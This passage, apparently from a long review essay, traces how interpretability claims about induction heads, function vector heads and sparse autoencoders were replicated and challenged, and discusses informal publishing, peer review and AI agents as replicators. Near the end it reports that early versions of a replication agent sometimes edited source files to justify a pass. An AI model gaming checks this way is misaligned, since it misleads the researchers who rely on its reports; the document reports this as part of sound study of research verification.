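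Blocking the heads' attention also doesn't separate the two explanations. In the letter task, it prevented the selected heads from reading the example labels, which a head that encodes the task probably needs too. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, later found that the most helpful heads of this type in three Pythia models put 34% to 52% of their attention on the labels. Rerunning the Llama-3-8B experiments with function vector heads excluded would be the most direct way to tell the two explanations apart.

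### Do induction heads turn into function vector heads?

Induction heads could still matter during training, even if a finished model hardly needs them for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt looked at eight snapshots from each Pythia model's training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that later became function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

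They prefer the explanation that induction is a stepping stone, where a head first learns the simple copying rule and then replaces it with something more general. They also considered that function vector heads might combine induction with another mechanism, but this fits poorly with the damage done by removing function vector heads that have low induction scores. The stepping-stone explanation doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

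Few-shot accuracy began rising around when induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads had fully developed, so induction heads may account for some of the early improvement. Yin and Steinhardt called the idea that induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads a conjecture, and proposed testing it by suppressing induction heads during training.

### Training without a reward for copying

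Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a version of that test. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. It leaves the text unchanged but ignores the model's predictions wherever an induction head could have supplied the answer. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and the figures here come from its revised version.

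The rule looks at pairs of adjacent tokens. The token at position j doesn't count towards the loss if the same pair has occurred earlier:

(xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) = (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) for some i < j

In the Harry Potter passage, "ley" counts only the first time it follows "urs". A repeated token still counts if it follows a different token, because an induction head couldn't have predicted it from that token. The model still reads the ignored tokens, but its predictions of them don't count.

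The team trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX. The rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, which gives an idea of how repetitive ordinary text is. After training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its heads had an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Many of the HAPAX model's highest-scoring heads attended to the right token but made the model less likely to predict it.

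Fewer training signals alone might have caused this, so the team trained a third model as a control, which ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this control model repeated random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

They then gave the first two models 34 "abstractive" tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in which the model normally has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. In some of these tasks the same answer can still turn up among the examples, so the team also ran a version that kept the correct answer out of them. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

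| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

In the standard version, the HAPAX model did almost as well overall as the ordinary model, despite being much worse at copying. It was far behind on the three sentence-level tasks but slightly ahead on the other 31, scoring about 20% compared with 19%. The ordinary model's score on the sentence-level tasks fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the answer no longer appeared among the examples, so most of its success on those tasks had depended on repeating an answer it had already seen.

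The HAPAX model's lead in the second version, 22.1% to 15.1%, is harder to interpret. If the task is to label reviews as positive or negative and the correct answer is "positive", leaving that answer out of the examples means they are all labeled "negative", which misleads any model that uses the labels. HAPAX also trains a model only on tokens that don't repeat an earlier pair, so the model probably learns to avoid repeating an answer that has already followed a colon. This hurts it in the standard version and helps it in the second. The standard version is therefore the better comparison of how much the models can learn from examples, and their scores there are close.

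Şahin and colleagues also checked the token-loss difference during training. It jumped in the ordinary model, as it had in 2022, but got worse in the HAPAX model. When they measured it only at positions where copying couldn't give the answer, the ordinary model showed no jump, and its score did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's. This strongly suggests that the sudden improvement Olsson and colleagues had seen came mostly from the model learning to copy.

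The experiment makes it less likely that few-shot learning needs a burst of induction heads to begin. In the version with the answer kept out, both models began to improve at similar points in training. Function vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and removing them still hurt performance. But HAPAX weakened induction heads without eliminating them, and the HAPAX model's copying partly recovered during training, from 86% worse than the ordinary model's after 5,000 steps to 66% worse at the end. Function vector heads might need only a few weak induction heads to develop.

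The study is also small. The main results come from one training run of each kind, with two further runs on different hardware and numerical precision. The team reports similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size reported. Both models answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much more capable model could do without copying. The random-token control stopped at 5,000 of the 19,900 steps.

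A stricter version of the rule also excluded tokens that merely resembled earlier ones, bringing the total excluded to 52.5% of the text. The model trained this way copied even less, and in the standard test it did significantly worse than the ordinary model on 17 tasks and better on seven. Şahin and colleagues point out that the stricter rule may also have removed useful training unrelated to copying.

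### More induction without better learning

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, took the opposite approach and encouraged induction. They inserted short strings of random tokens, each repeated once, into the training data of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. They began by inserting one before about half of the texts and gradually reduced that share to zero. These models had the same training budget as models trained only on ordinary text.

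Training on repeated strings increased induction activity, at least in the smaller models, but didn't reliably improve few-shot accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on tasks from Todd's collection. The repeated strings displaced some ordinary text, which might have cancelled out a benefit, but the results showed no sign that more training on copying improves learning from examples.

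The same study also includes evidence for induction heads. Removing the strongest ones from the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model lowered its score on Todd's tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. However, Sabry and Belz did not exclude function vector heads, so their result has the same weakness as Crosbie and Shutova's. It confirms that heads with high induction scores matter, but doesn't show that induction is the reason.

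### Tasks that do need induction heads

The clearest evidence for induction heads comes from repeated patterns. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) made sequences by shuffling blocks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", with random tokens in place of the letters. The token after "c" depends on which block it is in, so copying whatever followed "c" last time often gives the wrong answer. A harder version arranged the blocks into repeating groups.

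Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. After the team removed every induction head, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model still did better than chance, but its accuracy fell sharply. Removing an equal number of other heads made little difference.

Some of the induction heads learned to select the right earlier occurrence. In a passage about San Antonio and San Francisco that ended by returning to the Alamo, one of these heads attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco" after the final "San". An induction head in an early layer attended to both about equally. The selective heads depended on other heads that carried information about the preceding tokens. When the team removed one of those other heads, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier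 occurrences of the current token, but no longer chose the right block.

This result supports the 2022 suggestion that some induction heads do more than literal copying. The experiment shows that these models need induction heads to continue complicated repeated patterns. But the correct token was always somewhere in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models need these heads to translate a word or name a capital.

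A mechanism closely related to induction can pass along an operation instead of a token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (July 2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". The answer, 7, doesn't have to appear in the examples. The model uses a group of heads arranged much like an induction circuit, and each head contributes a different part of the operation "add one". None of these heads were among the function vector heads that Todd's procedure had identified, so the division into induction heads and function vector heads doesn't cover everything that models do with their examples.

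The boundary between induction heads and function vector heads also depends on how broadly researchers define induction. Other work describes "symbolic induction heads", which match abstract patterns such as ABA instead of particular tokens, and reports that they largely overlap with function vector heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this relationship in Gemma 2 2B. Adding a function vector for the ABA pattern to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With seven symbolic induction heads removed, the vector still raised it to 65%. For the ABB pattern, removing the heads made no difference. The function vector seems able to replace most of what these heads contribute.

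If "induction" includes any matching of abstract patterns, then some function vector heads are induction heads, and the 2022 claim looks much better supported. But this broad definition makes the claim much harder to disprove. Yin and Steinhardt's result is a fair test of the original claim because they used essentially the same narrow definition as Olsson and colleagues.

### Heads that work against each other

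A group of heads can do a lot even when removing it has a small effect. Wang gave three Pythia models prompts with four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule such as "the sum is above 7", and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Some of the heads that responded to the examples' labels consistently pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

In the smallest model, removing the helpful heads lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the harmful ones raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it. Across all six combinations of model and rule type, removing the harmful heads improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The intact models were bad at the task (the smallest scored 54.6% on one type of rule, where guessing gives 50%). One group of harmful heads hurt performance on the number rules but helped the model produce opposites.

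Wang studied candidate function vector heads, but the same thing could happen among induction heads. Their near-zero effect in Yin and Steinhardt's experiment therefore means that large models can do without them on these tasks, though some of them may still be active. HAPAX is useful here because it reached a compatible result without ablation.

How much a model uses induction heads also depends on how it was built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter design with two alternatives. One began as a shallow network and grew by duplicating its layers, and the other ran some of its layers twice. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt both few-shot performance and predictions late in a text more in the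 two alternatives than in the ordinary model. In the grown model, duplicating layers had copied early induction heads into later layers. Function vector heads still mattered in all three models, but the ordinary model's low dependence on induction heads evidently does not hold for every transformer.

### What is left of the 2022 claim

The claim that induction heads copy has become stronger. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, found them again in Pythia models as part of a wider set of replications. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models a separate component that can point to an earlier token and copy it. On a short test of random repetition, these models copied better than ordinary ones and had four induction heads instead of 13 to 15. This would be expected if induction heads mainly copy, since a model with another way to copy needs fewer of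 them.

The connection between induction heads and the token-loss difference also largely holds up, although it seems to weaken in larger models. The claim that induction heads are responsible for most few-shot learning in large models does not hold up. The best-controlled ablations contradict it for models between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and HAPAX makes it less likely that the heads play a large indirect role during training. None of these studies included a comparable test on a model close in size to the leading commercial ones, but induction heads tended to matter less as models grew, up to 7 billion parameters. They remain important when the answer, or the pattern that leads to it, is already in the prompt, which is common in code and long documents.

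Papers have kept repeating the original claim despite the evidence against it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (July 2025), which appeared five months after Yin and Steinhardt's paper, stated that removing induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning". It did not mention that the 2022 ablations used only small models and measured only the token-loss difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues wrote that Olsson and colleagues had traced the majority of transformers' in-context learning to these heads, dropping the original hedges. An overview, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), is more careful and attributes the causal evidence to the attention-only model.

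## What informal publishing did to the speed and quality of correction

Anthropic withdrew ghost gradients, a training trick for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), 58 days after announcing them. It took almost three years for anyone to publish a test that went against the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Anthropic had published both on the same website without journal review, so informal publishing alone can't explain the difference in speed.

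### How long each correction took

The numbers in brackets are months since the claim was first stated, ignoring the day of the month. A challenge counts only if somebody published it as a main point, which leaves out authors' caveats and appendices. A dash means there is no clear example.

| Claim | First stated | First replication | First serious challenge | First change of course by a major group |
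|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads copy | Dec 2021 | Mar 2022 (3) | Dec 2022 (12), on how they do it | — |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Mar 2022 | Jul 2024 (28) | Feb 2025 (35) | — |
| Toy networks store features in superposition | Sep 2022 | Sep 2022 (0) | Oct 2022 (1), on the geometry only | — |
| Real networks do the same | Sep 2022 | — | Nov 2026 (50) | Nov 2026 (50), researchers at Goodfire |
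| SAEs recover known features from synthetic data | Dec 2022 | Jun 2023 (6) | Dec 2022 (0), in forum comments | Apr 2023 (4), the original team |
| SAEs find interpretable features in language models | Sep 2023 | Oct 2023 (1) | Jan 2025 (16) | Mar 2025 (18), Google DeepMind |
| Ghost gradients beat resampling | Jan 2024 | Apr 2024 (3), with the opposite result | Feb 2024 (1) | Mar 2024 (2), Anthropic |
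| SAE errors are unusually harmful | Mar 2024 | — | Oct 2024 (7) | — |
| Simple methods steer better than SAEs | Jan 2025 | — | May 2026 (16) | — |

The last two rows are criticisms of SAEs, and these were challenged too. Jørgensen and Hansen took 16 months to respond to the steering result, about as long as critics had taken to question SAEs.

The gap between a claim and its first challenge depends on what counts as a challenge. For SAEs in language models, the table uses the January 2025 study of random transformers, which gives a gap of 16 months. Anthropic had reported a version of the same problem in an appendix in October 2023, and counting that would cut the gap to one month. Counting the September 2024 paper on feature absorption would make it 12. For superposition in real networks, the first Othello paper, from October 2022, seemed to show that a model did not store the board as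 directions. Counting it as a challenge would cut the gap from 50 months to one, but the table leaves it out because Neel Nanda answered the objection in 2023.

The induction heads claim has the widest range. The gap is zero if we count the weaknesses that Olsson and colleagues described in their own evidence in March 2022, and 44 months if we wait for HAPAX, the November 2025 experiment that trained models with less reward for copying. The replication date depends just as much on what we count. Anthropic published two replications with the paper, and if they are assumed to cover the main thesis, the gap to replication is zero instead of 28 months. Most of these choices still leave the narrow technical claims with short gaps and the broad claims about large models with long ones.

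### Cost and access

The ease and low cost of checking explain the short gaps well. The toy superposition experiments need only a few lines of code, and even a slow SAE training run cost about $10 in early 2024. Checking a whole paper takes longer. When Bai and colleagues asked human experts to rerun code and complete a checklist, research with human-written code often took the experts more than 3.35 hours. In *zroe1's shortform*, a student estimates that a junior researcher needs 10 to 25 hours to find out how solid an AI safety paper is. At that rate, a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year.

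But cost doesn't explain the 35 months well. Tom Lieberum had already listed likely induction heads in two public models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, in March 2022. Anyone with a decent graphics card could have removed those heads and measured few-shot accuracy that spring.

A quicker replication would probably have got the wrong answer. Crosbie and Shutova ran this kind of experiment in 2024 and seemed to confirm the claim, because heads with high induction scores often help to encode the task as well. Separating the two roles required a way to find function vector heads, which researchers didn't have until late 2023. So part of the delay came from lacking a method, and replicating sooner might only have made people more confident in the mistake.

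Access to code and trained models mattered more for SAEs. Conjecture kept its original code private, so other researchers had to write their own. Critics later used Google DeepMind's free Gemma Scope SAEs to find serious faults, because few of them could have afforded to train a comparable set. Nobody outside Anthropic can examine its 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet in the same way.

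Public code can also be incomplete or broken. Bai and colleagues looked at ten human-written code repositories. One accompanied a paper on erasing concepts from language models. The paper reported how well the method withstood attacks and what probes could still detect, but the repository contained no code for either experiment. Another repository, for a paper on how models represent characters' beliefs, included a notebook that wouldn't open because of a syntax error.

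### Unpublished null results

A researcher who fails to replicate a finding has little reason to write up the failure. *Reproducibility* (2025) gives the usual explanations: journals reject negative results, writing them up takes time away from other work, and few people cite them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) adds that interpretability has no signal of success as clear as the established benchmarks in most of machine learning, where a new method has to beat older ones and a bad method fails visibly.

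zroe1's post is a good example of what gets lost. It describes a paper with more than 100 karma (LessWrong's score for readers' votes) as "mostly false", with statistics that look good only because of a very specific evaluation set-up. Readers asked for the title, and zroe1 didn't feel comfortable giving it. One asked whether zroe1 had checked with the authors for missing details, which is a fair question, since a failed replication can be the replicator's fault. But without the title, nobody else can find out who was right.

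Money may be less of an obstacle than credit. One reader said they would probably donate at least $100,000 that year to an organisation that replicated important safety papers. Another offered $500 for a single attempt, with half paid only if the paper failed to replicate. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) mentions one such organisation, Second Look Research, and argues that checking small parts of other people's papers brings little prestige or career benefit.

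*Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (2025) describes similar pressures at every career stage in a long-established field with journals, so they don't come from informal publishing. It adds that part of a result's value can come from how hard it is for other groups to repeat.

Researchers published many negative results about SAEs from January 2025 onwards, but by then SAEs were the field's standard tool, so a failure was newsworthy. A student who trained an SAE in 2023 and found nothing interesting would have had much less to gain from saying so, and nobody knows how many such students there were.

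### The same people in different roles

Neel Nanda has held nearly every role in this history. He co-wrote the December 2021 paper that described induction heads, then started the TransformerLens code library. As an independent researcher, he showed that the Othello result, which had seemed to contradict the linear representation hypothesis, was consistent with it. In October 2023, Anthropic published his replication of its SAE article. He mentored people who trained and tested SAEs, and in 2025 he worked on two of the most damaging studies of them and helped explain why Google DeepMind was moving away from them.

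Other researchers who had tested published claims also went on to work on Anthropic's research. Adam Jermyn replicated Anthropic's toy model in 2022 and co-wrote its SAE article a year later. Subhash Kantamneni co-led the study in which SAE probes performed worse than simple baselines, then became a lead researcher on Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out a joint agenda for the field. Nanda co-wrote it, as did Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the superposition article, and Jeff Wu, who had replicated that article while at OpenAI and had since joined Anthropic.

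Elhage and colleagues explain that they invited comments from researchers with whom they had already discussed preliminary results. Across the articles on induction heads, superposition and SAEs, Anthropic published nine replications, and all nine agreed with the original. The replications still had value, since most of the replicators wrote their own code and Tom McGrath found a solution that the superposition team had missed. But they mostly covered the results that were quickest to reproduce, and none tested whether induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in a large model.

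There is little sign that these people protected each other's results. Chanin and Bloom exposed feature absorption while helping to maintain a library for training SAEs. Nick Cammarata rejected an interpretation of a circuit he had helped discover. The bigger problem with a small circle is that its members tend to know and overlook the same things.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that study the insides of language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been doing so since about 2016 and had a popular workshop from 2018. The mechanistic interpretability community began in computer vision and moved to language in 2021, and many of its members joined because they were concerned about AI risk. Until mid-2023, its members shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing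 at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI.

Many NLP researchers didn't know this work existed. When they found it, several complained on social media that it reinvented their methods and ignored better baselines. NLP researchers had already learned the need for random controls in 2018 and 2019, when they found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. SAE researchers had to relearn much the same lesson. A referee from NLP might well have asked Anthropic to move its 2023 scores for the shuffled model from the appendix to the main text.

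### What peer review added

None of the corrections in the table came from a referee. Most of these papers went through peer review late, and Anthropic's articles on induction heads, superposition and one-layer SAEs never did. ICLR published Cunningham and colleagues' SAE paper the year after its release, when other groups were already building on it.

Where a paper did go through a conference, the published version was often more careful:

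| Paper | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Makelov and colleagues on hand-built dictionaries | May 2024: SAEs control the model less well | ICLR 2025: includes newer, better SAEs |
| Heap and colleagues on random transformers | Jan 2025: title about what SAEs "can interpret" | ICLR 2026: title about the failure of the metrics |
| Korznikov and colleagues on frozen dictionaries | Feb 2026: SAEs don't reliably decompose a model | ICML 2026: the metrics can't certify that they do |

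It's hard to say how much credit the referees deserve for this. Aleksandar Makelov reported the improved SAEs on a forum within weeks of the first version, long before ICLR published anything. Lucy Farnik, a co-author of the random-transformers study, wrote on X in 2025 that one commenter's view was "likely true", apparently about the same paper. Lan and colleagues cite the post, but most people who read only the paper would not have seen it. The conference versions do at least put the more careful conclusion in the title or abstract, where later authors are likely to look before citing the work.

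Peer review didn't prevent contradictions either. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave incompatible explanations of how a small network learns group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2025, a third paper concluded that each was partly right and that their methods had made the explanations impossible to compare directly. A referee who saw only one of the first two papers could hardly have discovered this.

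### For and against publishing informally

The strongest argument for informal publishing is that it gives researchers a place to publish small corrections. A forum comment correctly diagnosed the problem with Conjecture's sparsity penalty, but no journal would have printed it. Google DeepMind's notes on ghost gradients also did not meet its standard for a paper. Under the usual system, both would probably have gone unpublished, and other groups would have repeated the mistakes.

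Informal publishing also makes it easier for researchers to change their minds, as Anthropic did about ghost gradients, and to share evidence they describe as preliminary, as Olsson and colleagues did.

Caveats can get lost when readers pass such results on. The abstract of the induction heads paper described its evidence as "preliminary and indirect", yet some later papers cite the claim as settled. Nobody has to update a forum post or tell the people who relied on it. Lan and colleagues point out that useful criticism is scattered over X threads, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers can't find it and it may disappear. Votes are no substitute for checking, as the paper that zroe1 wouldn't name suggests.

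Lan and colleagues want to keep informal publishing but organise it better. They propose a public platform for replications, null results and partial results, with software that records which claims depend on which others. The software would warn everyone following a claim if an assumption behind it turned out to be false. This could have helped with the induction heads claim. The platform would only work if researchers took the time to use it, and the team acknowledges that it has not yet recruited those users. Even if the platform made null results easier to post, it would not make hiring committees value them.

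In this history, informal publishing worked best when the authors needed the right answer soon. Anthropic wanted to train larger SAEs, so it had a strong reason to find out whether ghost gradients helped. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else had a comparable need to know whether induction heads explained most few-shot learning, because little practical work depended on the answer.

### Does the field have a paradigm?

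Even the field's name has no agreed meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Finding the causal mechanisms inside a model | Any study of a model's internals |
| Cultural | Work by the mechanistic interpretability community | Any interpretability research |

In its narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic interpretability" describes who wrote a paper, whatever its methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) acknowledges this usage but adopts a broader one that includes earlier and parallel work in NLP and computer vision. The choice of definition affects how independent a check looks. An NLP group that tests an Anthropic claim is an outsider under the narrow definition, but under the broad one it belongs to the same field, and Anthropic should have read its earlier papers.

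Different meanings of "mechanistic" also set different standards of proof. Under the narrow technical meaning, a convincing description of an SAE latent is not yet a mechanistic finding, because nobody has shown what the latent causes. Saphra and Wiegreffe note an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The usual account of induction heads would not meet it, because that account leaves out how the model detects a repeating pattern.

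Trott's description of the field as arguably "pre-paradigmatic" is only partly right. By 2024, researchers had the shared concepts, model problems and methods that Kuhn described. They talked about features and superposition, practised on the sentence about Mary and John going to the store, and used the same code libraries. The AI research system *Mechanist* includes a library of 32 standard methods in eleven families.

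The field lacks agreement about what counts as a result. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, finds no consensus on how to tell whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims can be falsified, reproduced and used for prediction. None passes all three tests. SAEs fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two.

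*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how much analysis choices affect findings about circuits, the groups of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Its plan was public before the main experiment began, which is still unusual in this field. When the analysis varied within defensible limits, findings flipped at a rate of 0.73. The choice of metric mattered most, but agreeing on a single metric would only lower the rate to about 0.59. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) likewise warns against relying on a single unstable estimate when searching for circuits.

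*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes another proposal, a control for claims that a few heads carry a hint given in the prompt. Removing those heads may change how the model explains its answer, but it might have the same effect with a different hint or no hint. The paper calls for a comparison that removes only the identity of the hint and keeps everything else as similar as possible. Only the difference between the effects of removing the heads in the two cases is evidence for the claim. The paper also warns that when researchers try one measure after another until something works, the final success is not evidence.

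Yin and Steinhardt's experiment used a similar logic. It removed induction heads but left intact the heads that encode the task. Shared tools had made it easy to repeat the 2022 measurements, but no standard required researchers to make this comparison, which helps explain why replications came much sooner than challenges.

### A comparison with psychology

In a well-known 2015 report, the Open Science Collaboration described its attempts to repeat 100 published psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. Anthropic's nine agreements out of nine look excellent by comparison.

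The two figures measure different things. The psychologists repeated studies from three journals whether or not the original researchers were keen, while Anthropic invited people who were already working on the topic and had often seen the results. Psychology experiments also depend on a new sample of people, whereas a trained language model gives almost exactly the same activations whenever it reads the same text. A competent replicator should therefore expect the same attention pattern, and the main risk is that everyone misinterprets it in the same way.

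A failed replication in psychology doesn't always mean the original was wrong, either. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) shows that significant findings can have low replicability even without selective publication or manipulated analyses. Researchers often plan a replication to have a high chance, for example 90%, of detecting the original effect. But estimates of the effect are noisy, so the true chance is lower on average than planned. A fairer comparison would test the main claims of 100 randomly chosen interpretability papers on new models, with suitable controls. Nobody has published such a study.

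### AI agents as replicators

AI agents could make one possible. Interpretability suits them unusually well because the experiments run entirely on computers and an agent can test many causal claims by changing the model. A speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, calls it a "dream problem" for research agents.

Bai and colleagues' agent found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had identified in the 30 pieces of research, and 51 that they had missed. It took about an hour to check a human-written repository, less than a third of the time that people often needed. When it couldn't run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from more than 80% to about 45%. It also needed supervision, because early versions sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass. The comparison with human reviewers is rough, because the experts were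 three of the paper's own authors and only one of them checked each piece.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. A second AI model then compared the agent's answers with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better than a system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one go.

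A more serious flaw in the comparison was that the agent could have relied on memory. It ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that could list the heads in the most famous of these circuits, and their roles, without running an experiment. To test this, the team mixed random noise into the experimental results. Performance fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of them, so the agent was using the evidence at least in part. Still, repeating a famous result is a poor test for a system that may have been trained on the paper, and more capable models are likely to have been trained on even more such papers.

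Some of the disagreements were evidence against the human researchers' conclusions. Earlier work had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. This small correction came from trying to use the published label as the right answer.

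*Mechanist* reduced the memory problem by testing recent papers and providing only the claim. Three human experts rated the soundness of its experiments, giving average scores between 83% and 92% on data, design, execution and analysis. These scores were about 9 to 13 points above those of Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. *Mechanist* did less well on safety topics, at 67%.

A narrower test, *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), has agents find the SAE latent for a given concept in one Gemma model and compares their choice with an expert's. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, tools for reading a model's internals haven't yet given such agents a clear advantage.

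*Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems trained on published papers inherit their bias towards positive results, and proposes a database of null results that such systems could search. Each entry would record the hypothesis, method, effect size and uncertainty. Without something like this, an AI agent asked about in-context learning could easily read several papers that repeat the 2022 claim about induction heads before finding one that tested it.
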